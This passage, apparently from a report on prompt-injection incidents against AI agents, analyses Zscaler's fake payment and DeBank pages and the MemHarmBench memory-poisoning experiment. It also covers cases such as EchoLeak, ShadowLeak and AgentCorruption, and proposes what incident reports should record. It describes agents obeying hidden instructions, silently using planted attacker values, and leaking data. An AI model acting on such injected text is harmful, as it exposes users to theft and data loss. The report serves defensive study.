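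The second campaign used a fake website for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when Zscaler also gave them the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. In this case, a harness that supplied a trusted reference prevented mistakes that otherwise capable models made.

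Zscaler's tests showed only what the models did in a laboratory, although the company wrote that they showed "measurable real-world impact". There is no confirmed case of an agent paying. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the amounts the page requested and may have come from earlier scams. The page also displayed its payment options to human visitors.

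Zscaler had not found a successful theft, but an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), stated that the campaigns had caused agents to make unauthorised payments, resulting in financial losses. Incident counts based on that monitor would therefore include a successful theft.

### What security companies' counts can show

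In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. That report, Zscaler's pages and the phishing emails that Barracuda found in October are together good evidence that criminals are interested in attacking agents this way.

Security companies observe their own customers' traffic, which isn't a random sample of what agents read, and they sell protection against the threats they report. Their examples can still prove that a technique is in use, because other people can inspect the pages and prompts. Their counts give a minimum number of attempts. To estimate how common attacks are, a company would also have to report how much traffic it examined, and to estimate the harm, it would have to track what the attempts led to.

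The search method also affects the findings. Microsoft observed that every prompt it found included an instruction to remember something or to favour a source in future. It recommends that customers search for words of this kind. If its own researchers searched in a similar way, they would have missed prompts that planted a false fact without using such words. The count of 50 distinct prompts also doesn't show how many people they reached.

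### Changing the model and the agent system separately

Each agent combines a model, a platform and access in one product, so individual cases can't show how much each part contributes to failures in general. An experiment can change one part at a time. In November, *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for planted memories by running two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with each of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

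1. In the first session, the agent read a business document containing a rule from the attacker, such as a different account for a reimbursement. The researchers checked whether the agent saved the rule.
2. They removed the document and started a new session that kept the agent's memory.
3. They gave the agent a legitimate task and checked whether it used the attacker's value, finished the task and behaved normally.

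In a test of GPT-5 and Gemini, each running in OpenClaw and Claude Code, the agent system affected the attack success rate much more than the model did. Each of the four combinations faced 192 cases three times, for 576 attempts. Among attempts in which the agent had saved the rule, changing the model moved the success rate by 1.4 percentage points in OpenClaw and 3.1 in Claude Code. Changing the agent system moved it by 12.5 points with GPT-5 and 17.0 with Gemini.

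The comparison looks different if it includes the attempts in which the agent never saved the rule. The share of all attempts that succeed is the share of rules saved multiplied by the share of saved rules that the agent then follows:

| Agent system | Model | Rules saved | Saved rules followed | Success over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
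| Claude Code | GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

The last column is calculated from the counts Wang and colleagues published and assumes that an agent never follows a rule it hasn't saved. In that column, changing the model changes the result by 5.2 points in OpenClaw and 7.8 in Claude Code. Changing the agent system also changes it by 5.2 points with GPT-5 and 7.8 with Gemini. Claude Code saved more of the attacker's rules than OpenClaw but followed a smaller share of them, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

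MemHarmBench is good evidence that the same model can behave differently in different agent systems, but weak evidence that the system matters more than the model. It covers only two models, both from 2025, which can't represent the range now in use. Google DeepMind's experiment found much larger differences between models.

The setup also limits the comparison between the agent systems. The task in the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which probably made it save more rules than it would in normal use. The researchers carried memory forward differently in each system, which could explain some of the gap. For OpenClaw, they copied selected memory files into a new workspace and disabled memory search, while Claude Code kept its stored state. The cases were synthetic, and GPT-5 graded the results.

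In 56% of the attempts with a saved rule, averaged across the four combinations, the agent used the attacker's value while completing the user's task and showing no unusual behaviour. A company investigating incidents would miss these cases if it looked only for failed tasks or erratic agents. In a smaller test with a newer model, Claude Code running on Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the attacker's preference in 40% of cases after seeing an image containing the instruction, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

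### What would have prevented each case

The answers in the table are judgements based on the public record, since nobody has rerun these cases with one part changed. "Better design" means ordinary software that checks who made a request, where data came from or where it is going. "Narrower access" means giving the agent less data, fewer tools or fewer places to send things.

| Case | A model that never obeyed injected text? | A better design? | Narrower access? |
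|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Yes, by blocking outgoing requests that contain private data | Yes, if replies could not load anything from outside addresses |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research | Yes | Yes, by checking the data in web addresses the agent composes | Yes, if the agent could not browse freely while connected to Gmail |
| Forged click, Claude for Chrome | No, because the prompt was Anthropic's own | Yes, by checking that a person had clicked | Partly, since fewer connected accounts would expose less |
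| AgentCorruption, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Not by itself, because the attacker was the agent's user | Yes, by keeping credentials out of the agent's reach | Partly, since one agent would still have been exposed |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Probably not, because the text arrived as the user's request | Yes, by asking the user before sending the prompt or saving a memory | Partly, since an assistant without memory would forget the instruction |
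| Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool | Probably, though agents often have to act on error messages | Yes, by stopping a tool's reply from authorising unrelated disclosures | Partly, since a sandbox would contain less to disclose |
| Payment pages found by Zscaler | Partly, since a false claim about a licence could still mislead it | Yes, by requiring the user to choose the recipient | Yes, if the agent could not pay without approval |

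Training models to ignore all injected text would prevent only some of the failures in this record. It would clearly have stopped the two email attacks, but it would not have stopped the forged click and would probably have done little against the buttons or the theft of credentials from AgentCore.

The "yes" in every row of the design column is weaker evidence than it seems, because once researchers have explained an attack, someone can nearly always name a check that would have blocked it. Designers have to choose their checks in advance and keep the product useful. Microsoft had a classifier, a link filter and a list of approved addresses, and EchoLeak got past all three.

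The way cases are selected also makes the platform look more responsible for failures. Researchers can reproduce a failure caused by a missing check every time, report it and receive credit when the company fixes it. A model that follows one malicious email in 500 is a less definite finding. Companies can also change ordinary software faster than they can retrain a model, so a record of fixes will contain more platform changes even if the models contributed just as much to the failures.

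Several failures had more than one cause. EchoLeak depended on a deceived model, a gap in the platform and access to private data, and removing any one of them would have stopped it. The public record therefore gives some support to training, platform design and limits on access as defenses. It can't establish whether the weakness is inherent in language models, because a model that was deceived in 2025 doesn't show how every future model will behave.

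The table leaves out incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their permissions with no attacker involved.

### What incident reports should record

To compare the causes properly, investigators would need to know how far each attack got. Let *N* be the number of times a malicious text entered an agent's context, *A* the number of times the model attempted the attacker's action, *E* the number of times the platform carried it out, and *L* the total loss. Then

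*L* = *N* × (*A* / *N*) × (*E* / *A*) × (*L* / *E*)

The ratio *A*/*N* mostly reflects the model, *E*/*A* the platform, and *L*/*E* the agent's access. None of the published cases supplies all of these figures. Zscaler's test gives a rough *A*/*N* for its own agent, while Microsoft counted distinct prompts without knowing *N*. For attacks like the forged click, where the model isn't deceived, a report would need to give the number of forged requests instead of malicious texts.

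A useful report would also include:

- the product, its version, the model and the relevant settings, since turning off approvals raised the Claude for Chrome flaw from high severity to critical;
- who wrote the text or made the request, which boundary it crossed, and whose authority the agent used;
- whether the result came from a researcher's test, an observed attempt or a confirmed loss, with the evidence for it;
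- when the company learned of the problem, what it changed and when, and whether anyone outside the company checked the fix.

A database limited to acknowledged vulnerabilities would miss some of the most informative cases. Amazon does not accept that AgentCorruption was a vulnerability, and as of 14 July the Claude for Chrome flaw had neither a CVE number nor a public advisory from Anthropic. Customers can't document such cases alone. In a case like ShadowLeak, the stolen data leaves from the provider's servers, so the provider may hold the only logs that could identify a victim.
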